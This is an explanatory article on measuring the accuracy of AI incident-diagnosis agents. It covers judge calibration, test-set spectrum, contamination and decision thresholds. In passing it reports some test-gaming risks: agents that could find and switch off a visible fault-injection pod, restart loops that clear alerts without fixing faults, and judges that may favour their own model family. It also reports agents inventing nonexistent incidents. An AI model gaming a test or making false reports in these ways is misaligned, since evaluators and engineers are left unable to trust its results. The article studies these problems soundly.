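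*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5's. With shared calibration, Gemma 3 appeared 22 points worse under this judge and 33 points worse under another, and both intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected scores were less wrong, showing Gemma 3 as 12 and 13 points worse. PPI++ with separate calibration sets correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead as 14 to 15 points.

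Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its interval. A large difference is a reason not to share a calibration set, but sharing can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet shared calibration made one look clearly better.

A judge may also favour agents built on its own model. Half of Clark and colleagues' pairings used Sonnet 4.6, which was also the judge. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of investigations into security breaches, averages the grades of three judges from different developers, and none gave noticeably higher scores to its own family of models. A security expert graded answers at 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores and agreed closely with the judges (a weighted kappa of 0.94). These results are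 reassuring, but error rates could still differ between agents even when average scores are similar.

A sound design for a leaderboard is to draw a random sample of each agent's diagnoses, hide the agents' names from the human graders and use PPI++ on each agent separately. Eight agents with 100 labels each require 800 human grades. Small samples can be misleading, because a judge that correctly fails all 20 wrong diagnoses in a calibration set could still have a specificity as low as 86%.

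### A judge that flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders in a live service. The agent doesn't diagnose incidents, but its automated quality check shows how the correction can fail completely. The check gave no positive results, meaning it found no defects, in 100 conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

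If the observed defect rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity − 1, which is never positive. The estimated defect rate is therefore zero or negative, however low the check's sensitivity is. Similarly, a judge that passes every diagnosis can produce an estimate above 100%. With an assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 70%, an observed pass rate of 100% gives a corrected accuracy of 117%. An impossible result like this shows that the assumed rates are wrong, but the evaluator can only learn the true accuracy from human labels.

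The judge in Zhang and colleagues' study did detect the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these, 114 concerned the customer's cart or order confirmation. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The live check did not use the scores, because it was programmed to react only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

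An incident judge could fail similarly if it notes that a diagnosis blames the wrong release but still marks it correct because its grading form covers only the service. Evaluators should therefore calibrate the final verdict, which is used to calculate accuracy, because the judge's comments may be much better than its verdict.

### When human graders disagree

All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct, but experts can disagree. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested a diagnosis system on 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks. For each incident, two experts compared the system's three top-ranked explanations with the known repair. One expert accepted at least one explanation in 9 cases, and the other in only 4. Using two language models as judges did not resolve the disagreement.

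The system's estimated accuracy would be about 75% if an evaluator calibrated the judge to the first expert, and about 33% if they calibrated it to the second. The evaluator cannot use a statistical correction to decide which figure is right. The experts first need to agree on what counts as a match, for example whether an explanation must include the mechanism or only lead an engineer to the right code. They can then grade a sample separately, discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions before they label the calibration set.

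Seegers and colleagues also checked whether the system named the source file that engineers had changed in the repair, a measure that requires no opinion. It did so in 10 of the 12 cases, but in three of those 10, neither expert accepted its explanation.

### Exact matching

Evaluators can avoid using a judge model by requiring a structured answer, such as a component and a fault type from fixed lists, and comparing it with the record. *Cloud-OpsBench* does this, and so do Riddell and colleagues, who use a judge model only to grade the reasoning behind the answer. This scoring costs little to run and is exactly reproducible.

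Exact matching is reliable when each cause has one agreed name, but less so with free text or overlapping labels. If the recorded cause is "port misconfiguration" and the agent selects "service misconfiguration", the answer is marked wrong even if the agent has found the faulty port. Exact matching rarely passes a wrong answer but can fail many right ones, so its specificity is high but its sensitivity can be low. Fu and colleagues gave up grading whether agents name the fault because text-pattern rules proved too brittle. Exact matching also can't assess an explanation or its evidence unless the evaluator turns these into structured fields too.

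### Executable checks

Evaluators can also let the agent attempt a repair and test whether the failure is gone. Dhatri C and Yashwanth do this in *Executable Ground Truth* with a benchmark called TraceRoot. An agent investigates structured logs and edits the faulty source file, and a program then tries to reproduce the failure from end to end. On five incidents, three models repaired all five and three repaired only one. The weaker models failed mainly because they never finished, which a judge that graded only completed reports would miss.

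The check has to test for more than a cleared alert. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, another benchmark, a program that simply keeps restarting pods can "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems, because the restarts clear the alert without removing the fault. Fu and colleagues instead measure the service under continuing traffic for three minutes after the agent stops, then restart the affected part or trigger the fault again. They also test each check's own sensitivity and specificity on a small scale, by requiring it to pass a known good repair and fail a run in which nobody changes anything.

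A passing check is strong evidence that the repair worked, but weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, 59% of the runs that included every step of the reference repair passed, compared with 5.5% of the other runs. Many runs with a complete repair failed because the agent either stopped before the system had recovered or made a harmful change after the repair. In SREGym, agents often repaired the system after a wrong diagnosis. Using a successful repair as a test for a correct diagnosis in these runs would give a J of 0.25 to 0.46, depending on the agent and the noise, compared with 0.6 for the 90%/70% judge.

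Executable checks also require a system that the evaluator can safely break and an agent that is allowed to change it. Evaluators can't use these checks to grade diagnoses of past incidents that nobody can recreate. They also can't use them to grade the diagnoses of a read-only agent like Kiro's unless someone else carries out the repair.

### Yes-or-no checklists

Checklists such as SREGym's still need a judge, but they give it narrower questions. They can cover what exact matching and executable checks miss, such as whether a diagnosis describes the mechanism or confuses a cause with its effects. The questions need factual answers. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The judges agreed well with the people on whether an explanation covered the cause and what to do about it. They agreed less well on whether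 it was brief enough, and the people also disagreed with each other about that.

A judge using a checklist can grade only what the items mention, and its overall verdict still needs calibration. Suppose a judge answers each of nine questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, and a diagnosis needs seven "yes" answers to pass. A diagnosis that meets all nine criteria passes 99% of the time, but one that meets exactly seven passes only 72% of the time. One that meets six should fail, but passes 11% of the time. The judge's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many borderline diagnoses an agent produces, and can differ between agents even if the judge is equally accurate on every question.

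## How the choice of test incidents changes the score

Even if every recorded cause is right and the grader never errs, an agent's score depends on which incidents it has to diagnose. An agent that diagnoses crashes well but slow memory leaks poorly will score high on a test set made up mostly of crashes. Medical researchers call the mix of cases in a study its spectrum, and they began to worry about it when promising tests did badly in ordinary practice.

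### Clear cases and healthy controls

An early study of a blood test for CEA, a protein that some tumours release, found raised levels in 35 of 36 patients with colorectal cancer, most of it advanced. Later studies found raised levels much less often in patients with small tumours, and fairly often in smokers and people with liver disease. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein used this example in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to argue that a study needs to include mild as well as severe cases, and that its comparison group needs to include people with conditions that doctors could mistake for the disease. Spectrum bias is the error that occurs when the mix of cases in a study differs from the mix in which the test will be used.

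Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues estimated the size of this error in 1999 from 184 accuracy studies. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

Diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group had odds ratios three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 would make sensitivity and specificity both appear to be about 87%.

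In 2006, Anne Rutjes and colleagues analyzed 487 studies and found that those comparing severe cases with healthy people had odds ratios 4.9 times as high, which would raise the same 80% to about 90%. But few studies had this design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result alone doesn't rule out that the design had no effect.

For a diagnosis agent, a severe case might be an injected fault that crashes one service and fills its log with errors. A healthy control might be an idle test system.

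### Spectrum and prevalence

A test's sensitivity does not change just because the condition becomes more or less common. The agent that detects 90% of the incidents that deployments cause might find 96% of the obvious ones, such as a release that crashes on startup, and 60% of the subtle ones, such as a release that leaks memory for a day.

| | Obvious | Subtle | Agent finds | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
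| Original year | 250 | 50 | 270 | 90% |
| Half as many, same mix | 125 | 25 | 135 | 90% |
| Same number, harder mix | 100 | 200 | 216 | 72% |

In the middle row, deployment-caused incidents are rarer than in the first row but no harder to diagnose. This changes how much an engineer can trust a "yes" from the agent, but not the share of deployment-caused incidents it catches. The last row has as many of these incidents as the first, but the agent misses 84 of them instead of 30.

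The distinction is less clear when the agent is asked only "What caused this?" The overall score is then an average of the agent's success rates on each kind of cause, weighted by how often that cause occurs in the test set. If an agent finds 90% of expired certificates and 50% of memory leaks, its score falls when leaks make up a larger share of the test set, even though it is no worse at finding either. An evaluator can treat the frequency of each cause as part of the case mix.

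### Reweighting the score

If an agent is right on 90% of easy incidents and 40% of hard ones, it scores 80% on a test set where 80% of the incidents are easy (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%). If only 30% of the incidents in production are easy, it will be right on 55% of them (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40%).

A second agent that correctly diagnoses 75% of both easy and hard incidents would score lower than the first on the test set but 20 percentage points higher in production. The two agents score the same when 70% of incidents are easy, so a company needs a rough estimate of its own share of easy incidents before it picks one.

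The correction is the one that adjusted for minor incidents without a recorded cause:

Estimated accuracy in production = sum over groups of (group's share of production incidents × agent's accuracy on that group)

To use it, the company has to sort its test incidents and production incidents into the same groups, and the grouping can't depend on the agent's answers. If "hard" means that the agent failed, the accuracy on hard incidents is zero by definition. The company could instead group incidents by the number of services affected, the layer of the system at fault or the time engineers took to find the cause without the agent.

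The reweighted score is imprecise when a group contains few incidents. In a test set of 80 easy and 20 hard incidents, the original score of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The reweighted score of 55% has a margin of about 15 points, because the 20 hard incidents count for 70% of it. If the test set had 30 easy and 70 hard incidents instead, the margin would be about 9 points.

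The assumption most likely to fail is that incidents within a group are equally hard in the test and in production. If the company's hard incidents are harder than the benchmark's, and the agent diagnoses only 20% of them correctly, its accuracy in production is 41%, not 55%. Changing the weights cannot correct this error, so the company would need to divide the incidents into finer groups or include some of its own in the test.

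SREGym's published results are detailed enough for this calculation. Clark and colleagues divide its 90 problems into 34 ported from two older benchmarks, 43 with similar failures in other applications and components, and 13 of new kinds, such as disk errors and combinations of faults. The last column in this table shows the calculated rates for an imaginary company where half of all incidents are of the new kinds. All figures are diagnosis success rates without added noise.

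| Agent and model | Ported | Similar | New kinds | All 90 problems | If half were new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 81.4% | 38.5% | 72.6% | 58% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.5% | 78.3% | 25.6% | 70.0% | 52% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.6% | 62.8% | 33.3% | 61.5% | 50% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 15.4% | 40.4% | 30% |

Codex would have ranked first on a benchmark made up only of the ported problems. Its lead over Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 is 8.5 points on all 90 problems but would be only about 2 points at the imaginary company.

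The column for new kinds is also the least reliable, since each of its 13 problems accounts for nearly 8 percentage points. When Clark and colleagues added noise, Claude Code's success on these problems rose from 15 of 39 runs (38.5%) to 20 (51.3%). Noise is unlikely to have helped, so chance probably explains much of the change.

One of the new kinds is a metastable failure, in which a system keeps failing after the original trigger has gone. In SREGym's version, a hotel-booking application gives up on each connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. Under heavy load, a brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out together, and the retries then keep the system overloaded. The agents usually identified the part of the problem inside the application, which is visible in traces and settings, but none ever identified both interacting components.

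### Benchmarks that simple rules can solve

A test set can be so easy that crude methods score about as well as good ones. Fang and colleagues, who injected the 9,152 faults into TrainTicket, wrote a deliberately crude method, SimpleRCA, to check for this. It raises an alert when a metric leaves its normal range, when a service's slowest requests take several times longer than usual, or when words such as "ERROR" appear much more often in the logs. It then picks the service with the most alerts as the root cause.

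The table shows how often SimpleRCA and a published method ranked the right service first on five older datasets.

| Dataset and application | SimpleRCA | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| RE2, OnlineBoutique | 47% | 14% (BARO) |
| RE2, TrainTicket | 80% | 67% (BARO) |
| Nezha, TrainTicket | 93% | 87% (Nezha) |
| Nezha, OnlineBoutique | 91% | 93% (Nezha) |
| Eadro, TrainTicket | 81% | 99% (Eadro) |

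The crude rules did not win on every dataset, and some of their wins reflect BARO's weaknesses as much as the rules' strengths. On two other datasets, BARO never ranked the right service first but had it in the top three in 83% and 90% of cases, so something else must have regularly ranked above the right service.

The rules did well because, in most cases in the older datasets, the faulty service also had the most prominent symptoms. Such incidents resemble patients with advanced cancer. A method can solve them by picking the service with the most prominent symptoms, without tracing how a fault in one place produced symptoms in another. Traffic was also light, and requests in most of the datasets passed through chains of only two or three calls.

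Fang and colleagues' own benchmark covers 25 types of fault in an application with 50 services and changing traffic. Eleven published methods ranked the correct service first in an average of 21% of cases, and the best did so in 37%. The methods were not language model agents, so these figures do not predict how an agent would perform. But they show that a score above 90% on an older dataset is a poor guide to performance on incidents where the service with the strongest symptoms is affected by a fault in another service.

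Adding a crude baseline, such as counting alerts, to any evaluation takes little work. If the baseline solves 80% of the test incidents, an agent that solves 85% is only five percentage points better.

### Unrelated signals

Real systems always have minor faults, but Datadog's early test incidents preserved only the signals tied to the root cause. Barton compares these incidents to an open-book exam "with only the relevant pages". Datadog's engineers then expanded each snapshot to include components that shared a platform, team or monitor with the affected ones, or had similar names. The agent's pass rate fell by roughly 11%.

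The extra signals may not explain the whole fall, because the set of incidents changed too. Datadog had to discard many old labels and regenerate them, and ended up with 35% fewer. Suppose it began with 1,000 labels and a pass rate of 80%. An 11% fall would take the pass rate to about 71%. Losing 350 easy labels, with a pass rate of 96%, would be enough to produce the same fall. Datadog could separate the two effects by running the same version of the agent on the remaining incidents, with and without the extra signals.

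Clark and colleagues tested each agent on the same 90 SREGym problems with and without noise. The noise was two randomly chosen disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes, such as an unrelated pod restarting or a few dropped requests. Diagnosis success fell by 10 to 11 percentage points for three of the four agent-model pairings and by 2 points for the fourth, which was the weakest.

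Judging by the records of these runs, this happened because every agent tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the incident, even when it was noise. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the anomaly the agent was investigating.

Barton reports that the wider snapshots made Datadog's tests better at predicting how the agent behaved in production. This result fits Ransohoff and Feinstein's advice about comparison groups. A test set needs components that look faulty but did not cause the incident, just as a cancer study needs patients whose symptoms have a cause other than cancer.

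### Leads that reverse on another system

A company usually runs one system, but benchmarks tend to rank methods by their average over several. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) examined how often an average lead holds on each system separately. They ran 16 methods on 778 cases from 11 subsystems (separate applications or traffic scenarios) in three benchmarks. Ten methods were published and six were simple rules and baselines, but none was a language model agent.

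For each pair of methods, Hu and colleagues calculated one method's lead over the other on every subsystem of a benchmark. The average of these leads is the margin, and their standard deviation is the spread. If one method leads another by 20, 15 and 25 points on three applications, the margin is 20 and the spread is 5. If the leads are instead 55, 10 and −5 points, the margin is still 20 but the spread is 31, and a company that runs the third application would do better with the other method. A leaderboard that publishes only averages shows the same 20-point lead in both cases.

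Of the 15 leads among published methods with a margin larger than their spread, 14 held on every subsystem. Of the 8 leads with a smaller margin than their spread, 6 reversed on at least one subsystem.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. With three subsystems, a method's lead on any one of them can't be more than 1.15 spreads below its average lead, so a method with a larger average lead must be ahead on all three. With four subsystems, the limit is 1.5 spreads. The 14 out of 15 result is therefore less surprising than it seems. The audit's new finding is that about a third of the comparisons between published methods have fragile leads.

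Hu and colleagues also left out one subsystem at a time, ranked the methods on the rest, and checked on the left-out subsystem whether each method beat the one ranked just below it. In 8 of 36 comparisons, the higher-ranked method did worse. In all 8, its lead in the ranking was smaller than the spread of that lead.

New telemetry can change a ranking even when the application stays the same. In a second release of three of the applications, 6 of 18 comparisons changed sign. Five of these involved BARO, which gave first place to a disk metric that was missing from the original release.

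The software that runs a benchmark can affect scores as much as its incidents do. For some cases, one benchmark supplies both a full export of the metrics and a shorter summary. Its documentation describes the summary, but its code reads the full export. BARO's accuracy on the TrainTicket cases, averaged from top-one to top-five, was 0.78 with the summary and 0.26 with the full export. Another method depended on a function that a newer version of a library had removed. It returned the metrics in the order it had received them, without reporting an error, and the benchmark scored that order as a ranking of suspects.

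### One model, two very different scores

In October 2026, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, announced that a version for on-call work had scored 100% on SREGym-Lite, a smaller selection of SREGym's faults. Five months earlier, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) had reported that the best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. The two tests have different incidents, agents and scoring rules, so the difference between these scores doesn't show how much agents improved in those five months.

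| | SREGym-Lite | ITBench-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 17 faults in live systems | 59 saved snapshots |
| Agent | Chosen by each entrant | The same simple agent program for every model |
| Success | The diagnosis passes and the repair works | Share of the named components that are causes, or zero if any cause is missing |
| Best score | 100% (October 2026) | 47% (May 2026) |

The scoring rules alone could produce most of the gap. An agent that always finds the one true cause but also names one component that wasn't at fault would score 50% on ITBench-AA, but it could pass every incident on SREGym-Lite, because the checklist allows two wrong answers out of nine and the repair may still work. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated at length often lost points this way, by adding accompanying symptoms or the tool that had injected the fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview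 averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%.

Newer models don't fully explain the gap, because later results for GPT-6 Astra also differ widely between the two tests. With this model, both Devin and a competing agent called CloudThinker scored 100% on SREGym-Lite. On the undated leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, the top three are GPT-5.6 Sol with 56.2%, Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra was also tested but isn't in the top three, so it must have scored 52.5% or less.

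The clearest evidence of progress comes from comparisons that change only the model. On ITBench-AA, the best score rose from 47% to 56.2% with the same agent program and scoring rule. The two scores are comparable only if Artificial Analysis did not change the tasks in between, and with 59 tasks, a rise of nine points could be partly luck. On SREGym-Lite, CloudThinker scored 76.5% with Claude Opus 5 and 100% with GPT-6 Astra, although its developers may also have improved the agent.

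*Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) plots each model's best published score on SREGym-Lite over time. The scores rise from 45.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 100%, but they come from different agents. Sonnet 5's score comes from Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol's from Codex, and the newest models' from Devin. Some of the rise may be due to Devin rather than the models, because Devin has a second agent that looks for mistakes in the first one's reasoning.

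In the original *ITBench* of 2025, agents resolved 11.4% of the incidents of this type, but they had to repair a system, whereas ITBench-AA requires only a diagnosis. The 2025 result therefore can't be treated as an earlier point in the same trend either.

An agent that diagnoses all 17 faults in a test correctly may still fail on similar faults. With a true success rate of 84%, it would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Repeating each fault adds little information if the agent gets the same result each time. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) ran a diagnosis program five times on each of the 21 faults in an older version of SREGym-Lite. The program passed 80 of the 105 runs (76.2%), but every fault gave the same result all five times, so the 105 runs held little more information than 21 would have. The margin of error is about 18 percentage points, not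 the 8 that an evaluator would calculate by treating the runs as independent.

That program is also a useful baseline because it contains no language model agent. Ordinary code collects the evidence, and a small model called Jev only selects from lists, such as which component is the likely origin and which piece of evidence best supports the answer. In one problem, pods kept running out of memory because a Kubernetes add-on was cutting their limit from 256 to 16 mebibytes as they started. The code itself detected the mismatch and identified the add-on. A typical diagnosis took about 15 seconds, and using Jev for all 105 diagnoses cost about 15 cents.

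SREGym's own developers wrote the program and know what kinds of mismatch their faults create, so this may not mean that the faults are easy. The smaller set also doesn't seem easier than the full benchmark. Claude Code completed 45.1% of the 17 faults from diagnosis to repair with Sonnet 5, whereas with the older Sonnet 4.6 it had completed 60.7% of the full set of 90 without noise.

Because SREGym-Lite changed from 21 faults to 17, its scores from early September and mid-October are also not directly comparable. Benchmark maintainers have good reasons to replace problems, but they could rerun a few older agents on each new version so that readers can tell whether a higher score comes from a better agent or an easier test.

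Rachleff and colleagues write that production investigations involve old, convoluted systems and far more telemetry, and that agents there "still stop at the first plausible root cause", so they do not take the perfect score to mean that diagnosis is solved. Clark and colleagues saw the same behavior in their noisy runs.

### Healthy systems

Few incident benchmarks include healthy systems, and leaving them out can change which agent looks better. Suppose 40 of a company's next 100 alerts have no fault behind them. One agent diagnoses 80% of real faults correctly but names a cause for every alert, so it handles 48 of the 100 correctly. Another diagnoses 70% of real faults correctly but recognises 90% of the false alarms, so it handles 78 correctly. A benchmark without healthy systems would rank the first agent higher.

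Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested their company's product, which gives agents a map of how a system's components depend on one another. They asked four agents questions about a demonstration shop with 24 services, once when it had a fault and once when it was healthy. Some agents reported nonexistent incidents in the healthy shop. With Causely's map, these false reports disappeared for one agent and halved for another.

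Agents without the map also did more work when nothing was wrong. Claude Code averaged 348 seconds per question about the healthy shop, 3.8 times as long as with a real fault, and used 7.2 times as many tokens. Dalal and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any sign in the raw telemetry that an agent can stop looking.

Causely has an interest in the comparison, and its 72 runs cover only two states of one application. This is a little like testing a scan 72 times on one patient and one healthy volunteer. The finding that agents invent incidents is still plausible, because asking an agent to investigate implies that there is something to find.

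A good set of no-fault cases would include alerts that went off for harmless reasons, because a completely quiet system may not be the best control. In medicine, healthy volunteers make a test look more specific than it is, because real patients without the disease usually have some other complaint. Most false alarms likewise have some explanation, such as a marketing campaign that doubles traffic, a nightly backup that slows a disk, or an alert threshold set too low. An agent that correctly clears an idle test system could still blame the database when a backup slows the disk. The answer key for that case would accept "the backup caused this, and nothing needs repair".

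### Incidents that models may have seen before

An agent can also do well on an incident because its model learned the answer in training. Cloudflare's review of its November 2025 outage and dozens of articles about it are public. A model trained on them could name the permissions change that caused the outage without analyzing the telemetry. Researchers call this contamination. It makes a test set easier than new incidents of the same kind would be.

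Public benchmarks have the same weakness if their answer keys are online. Even without the answers, a model may know the test applications. For example, TrainTicket appears in SREGym, Cloud-OpsBench, Fang and colleagues' benchmark and several older datasets. Its code and documentation are public, so a model may already know which service calls which. The model will not have this advantage in a company's private system.

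To guard against contamination, ITBench-AA combines 40 public tasks with 19 private ones. A much higher score on the public tasks would suggest contamination, but with only 19 private tasks, any difference that isn't very large could be due to chance. If a model scored 60% on the public tasks and 45% on the private ones, the margin of error on the 15-point gap would be about 27 points. The private tasks may also be harder, so it helps to compare the gap with the gap for a model trained before the public tasks appeared.

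Companies can test on their own unpublished incidents, but a similar problem arises if they also train on them. In October 2026, Datadog introduced Scout 1.0, a model for its incident agent. According to *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026), Datadog trained the model on simulations built from past incidents and from the telemetry of real alerts. It then tested Scout on thousands of evaluation points from its own alerts, and on SREGym. Datadog says that Scout matched two leading models on its target scenarios at a third to an eighth of the cost.

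If incidents from the same services appear in both training and testing, Scout may score higher than it would at a company with different software. Such a test is legitimate if Datadog wants a model for systems like its own, but other companies would learn more from the SREGym results. A team that trains and tests on its own incidents can reduce the overlap by training on incidents before a certain date and testing only on later ones, preferably including some from services that do not appear in training.

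Test systems can also contain clues to the fault that a production system would not. In ITBench and the older benchmark AIOpsLab, the program that injects the fault runs as a visible pod, so an agent can find it and switch it off. Clark and colleagues hide SREGym's injection software from agents for this reason.

### The case for injected faults

Most of these problems may be reasons to prefer real incidents to artificial ones, because real incidents come with the right noise, the right mix of causes and plausible false alarms. Injected faults also have advantages that a company's records lack.

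Evaluators who cause the faults themselves know what they broke and can also repeat the same fault under different conditions. Clark and colleagues could measure the effect of noise only because they could run the same faults with and without it. A company can't rerun a past outage with less noise, so if it compares quiet and noisy incidents from its records, it can't tell whether the noise or the fault made the noisy ones harder to diagnose.

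Injection also provides enough rare cases to measure. A company that has two disk failures a year would wait a decade for 20 of them. Repeating one fault adds little information, so evaluators also need variety. SREGym's injectors allow 3,623 workable combinations of fault and component, about 40 times the number of problems in the benchmark. New combinations also make it harder for a model to succeed from memory.

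Many benchmarks inject faults with tools that produce a symptom directly, for instance by dropping network packets or killing a pod. Clark and colleagues object that the only real remedy is then to stop the tool, so there is no defect for an agent to find. They prefer to plant a defect, such as a wrong port number or a buggy release.

The designers of a fault-injection benchmark choose how often each kind of fault appears, so the benchmark can't show how often each kind occurs in production. A company shouldn't expect 13 of every 90 incidents to be of SREGym's new kinds, for example. It can use injected faults to measure its agent's accuracy on each kind of incident, then weight those results by how often each kind appears in its own records. It should then compare the predicted accuracy with the agent's accuracy on a random sample of real incidents. If the agent finds 80% of injected memory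 leaks but only half of the real ones, the injected leaks are too easy, and the company needs to make them more like its own before it trusts the weighted score.

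## What a score says about the next diagnosis

Reweighting estimates how often an agent will be right across all of a company's incidents. But when the agent attributes an incident to the latest deployment, the engineer on call wants to know how likely that particular diagnosis is to be correct before rolling the deployment back.

### Predictive value

This probability is the predictive value of the agent's "yes". It was 79% in the earlier example, where the agent had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and deployments caused 30% of the company's incidents. Suppose deployments cause only 50 of 1,000 incidents at another company. The same agent correctly blames a deployment for 45 of those 50 incidents, but it also wrongly blames one for 95 of the other 950, or 10%. Its "yes" is right in 45 of 140 cases, or 32%, even though the agent answers 90% of incidents correctly at both companies.

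Bayes' rule gives the general formulas, where p is the share of incidents that deployments cause:

Positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

| Incidents caused by deployments | "Yes" is right | "No" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
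| 30% | 79% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |

Predictive values from a benchmark can therefore mislead. Pavlou and colleagues explain that medical studies can't measure them directly if researchers recruit patients and healthy controls separately, because the researchers then decide how common the disease is in the study. The designers of a fault-injection benchmark likewise decide how common each fault is. If half of their faults are bad deployments, this agent's "yes" will be right 90% of the time on the benchmark, however common bad deployments are in production.

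When an agent can name any cause, each cause has its own predictive value. Suppose expired certificates cause 10 of 100 incidents, and the agent names an expired certificate as the cause in 9 of those 10 and in 6 of the other 90. Its certificate diagnoses are right 9 times in 15, a predictive value of 60%, even if it is right in 85% of incidents overall.

### Likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios make this calculation short enough to do during an incident. The positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), is how many times as often the agent answers "yes" when a deployment is the cause as when it isn't. The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, makes the same comparison for "no" answers. This agent's ratios are 9 and 0.11.

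To use a likelihood ratio, the engineer converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio. If the ratio for a "yes" is 9, a starting probability of 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, rises to odds of 27 to 7, or 79%. A starting probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, which become 9 to 19, or 32%.

A common rule of thumb treats a positive likelihood ratio above 10 as strong evidence. *Sense and sensibility* applies it to rules for detecting shifts in time series, which is similar to what a monitoring alert does. But a ratio of 10 raises a 5% probability only to 34%, so a diagnosis backed by "strong evidence" can still be more likely wrong than right.

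People can also overestimate how strongly a result supports a diagnosis. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, the median practitioner treated a positive exercise stress test as if its likelihood ratio for heart disease were 21. Published estimates range from 2.0 to 2.7. If a patient has a 10% chance of disease before the test, a ratio of 21 would raise it to 70%, but the published ratios raise it only to about 20%. Engineers may likewise give too much weight to a well-written incident report.

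*Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* notes that likelihood ratios also vary with the setting, the patients and any earlier tests. Similarly, an agent's answer adds less when it relies on evidence the engineer has already considered. Suppose the engineer sees that a release went out just before the outage and estimates a 60% chance that it is the cause. Multiplying the odds by 9 would raise that to 93%. But if the agent also relies on timing, it might say yes in 95% of incidents where a recent release is the cause and 50% of those where a recent release is not. Among incidents with a recent release, its likelihood ratio is then only 1.9, and the probability is 74%.

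### When to act on a diagnosis

Whether 79% is high enough depends on what the engineer stands to gain or lose. Suppose that rolling back a guilty deployment ends the incident 30 minutes sooner, and rolling back an innocent one costs 60 minutes. If the diagnosis has a probability q of being right, a rollback saves 30q − 60(1 − q) minutes on average. This is positive when q is above 60/90, or 67%. More generally:

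Threshold = cost of a wrong action / (cost of a wrong action + benefit of a right action)

Rolling back after every "yes" saves an average of 11 minutes per rollback at the first company and loses an average of 31 minutes at the second. If a wrong rollback wasted only 5 minutes, the threshold would be 14%, and the second company should try the rollback even though the diagnosis is probably wrong.

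The threshold also shows when the agent is worth asking. With a threshold of 67%, a "yes" justifies a rollback only if the probability before asking the agent was above 18%. If it was above 95%, the engineer should roll back even after a "no". The answer can therefore change the decision only when the starting probability is between 18% and 95%. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* uses treatment thresholds similarly, to find the range of probabilities in which doctors should offer a heart scan.

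### Comparing agents with decision curves

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to compare tests by the consequences of acting on them. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate it with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. This doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The method uses these odds to weight false positives:

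Net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

Here n is the number of cases. With a threshold of 67%, the weight is 2, so one needless rollback cancels out two correct ones.

The second agent from the earlier example was also right in 90% of incidents, but it blamed deployments more cautiously, with 210 true positives and 10 false positives. The table shows net benefit per 100 incidents, in units of one correct rollback. A policy of never rolling back has a net benefit of zero.

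| Threshold | First agent | Second agent | Always roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26.9 | 21.0 | 28.6 |
| 14% | 25.8 | 20.8 | 18.3 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 20.0 | −40 |
| 67% | 13.0 | 19.0 | −110 |
| 90% | −36.0 | 12.0 | −600 |

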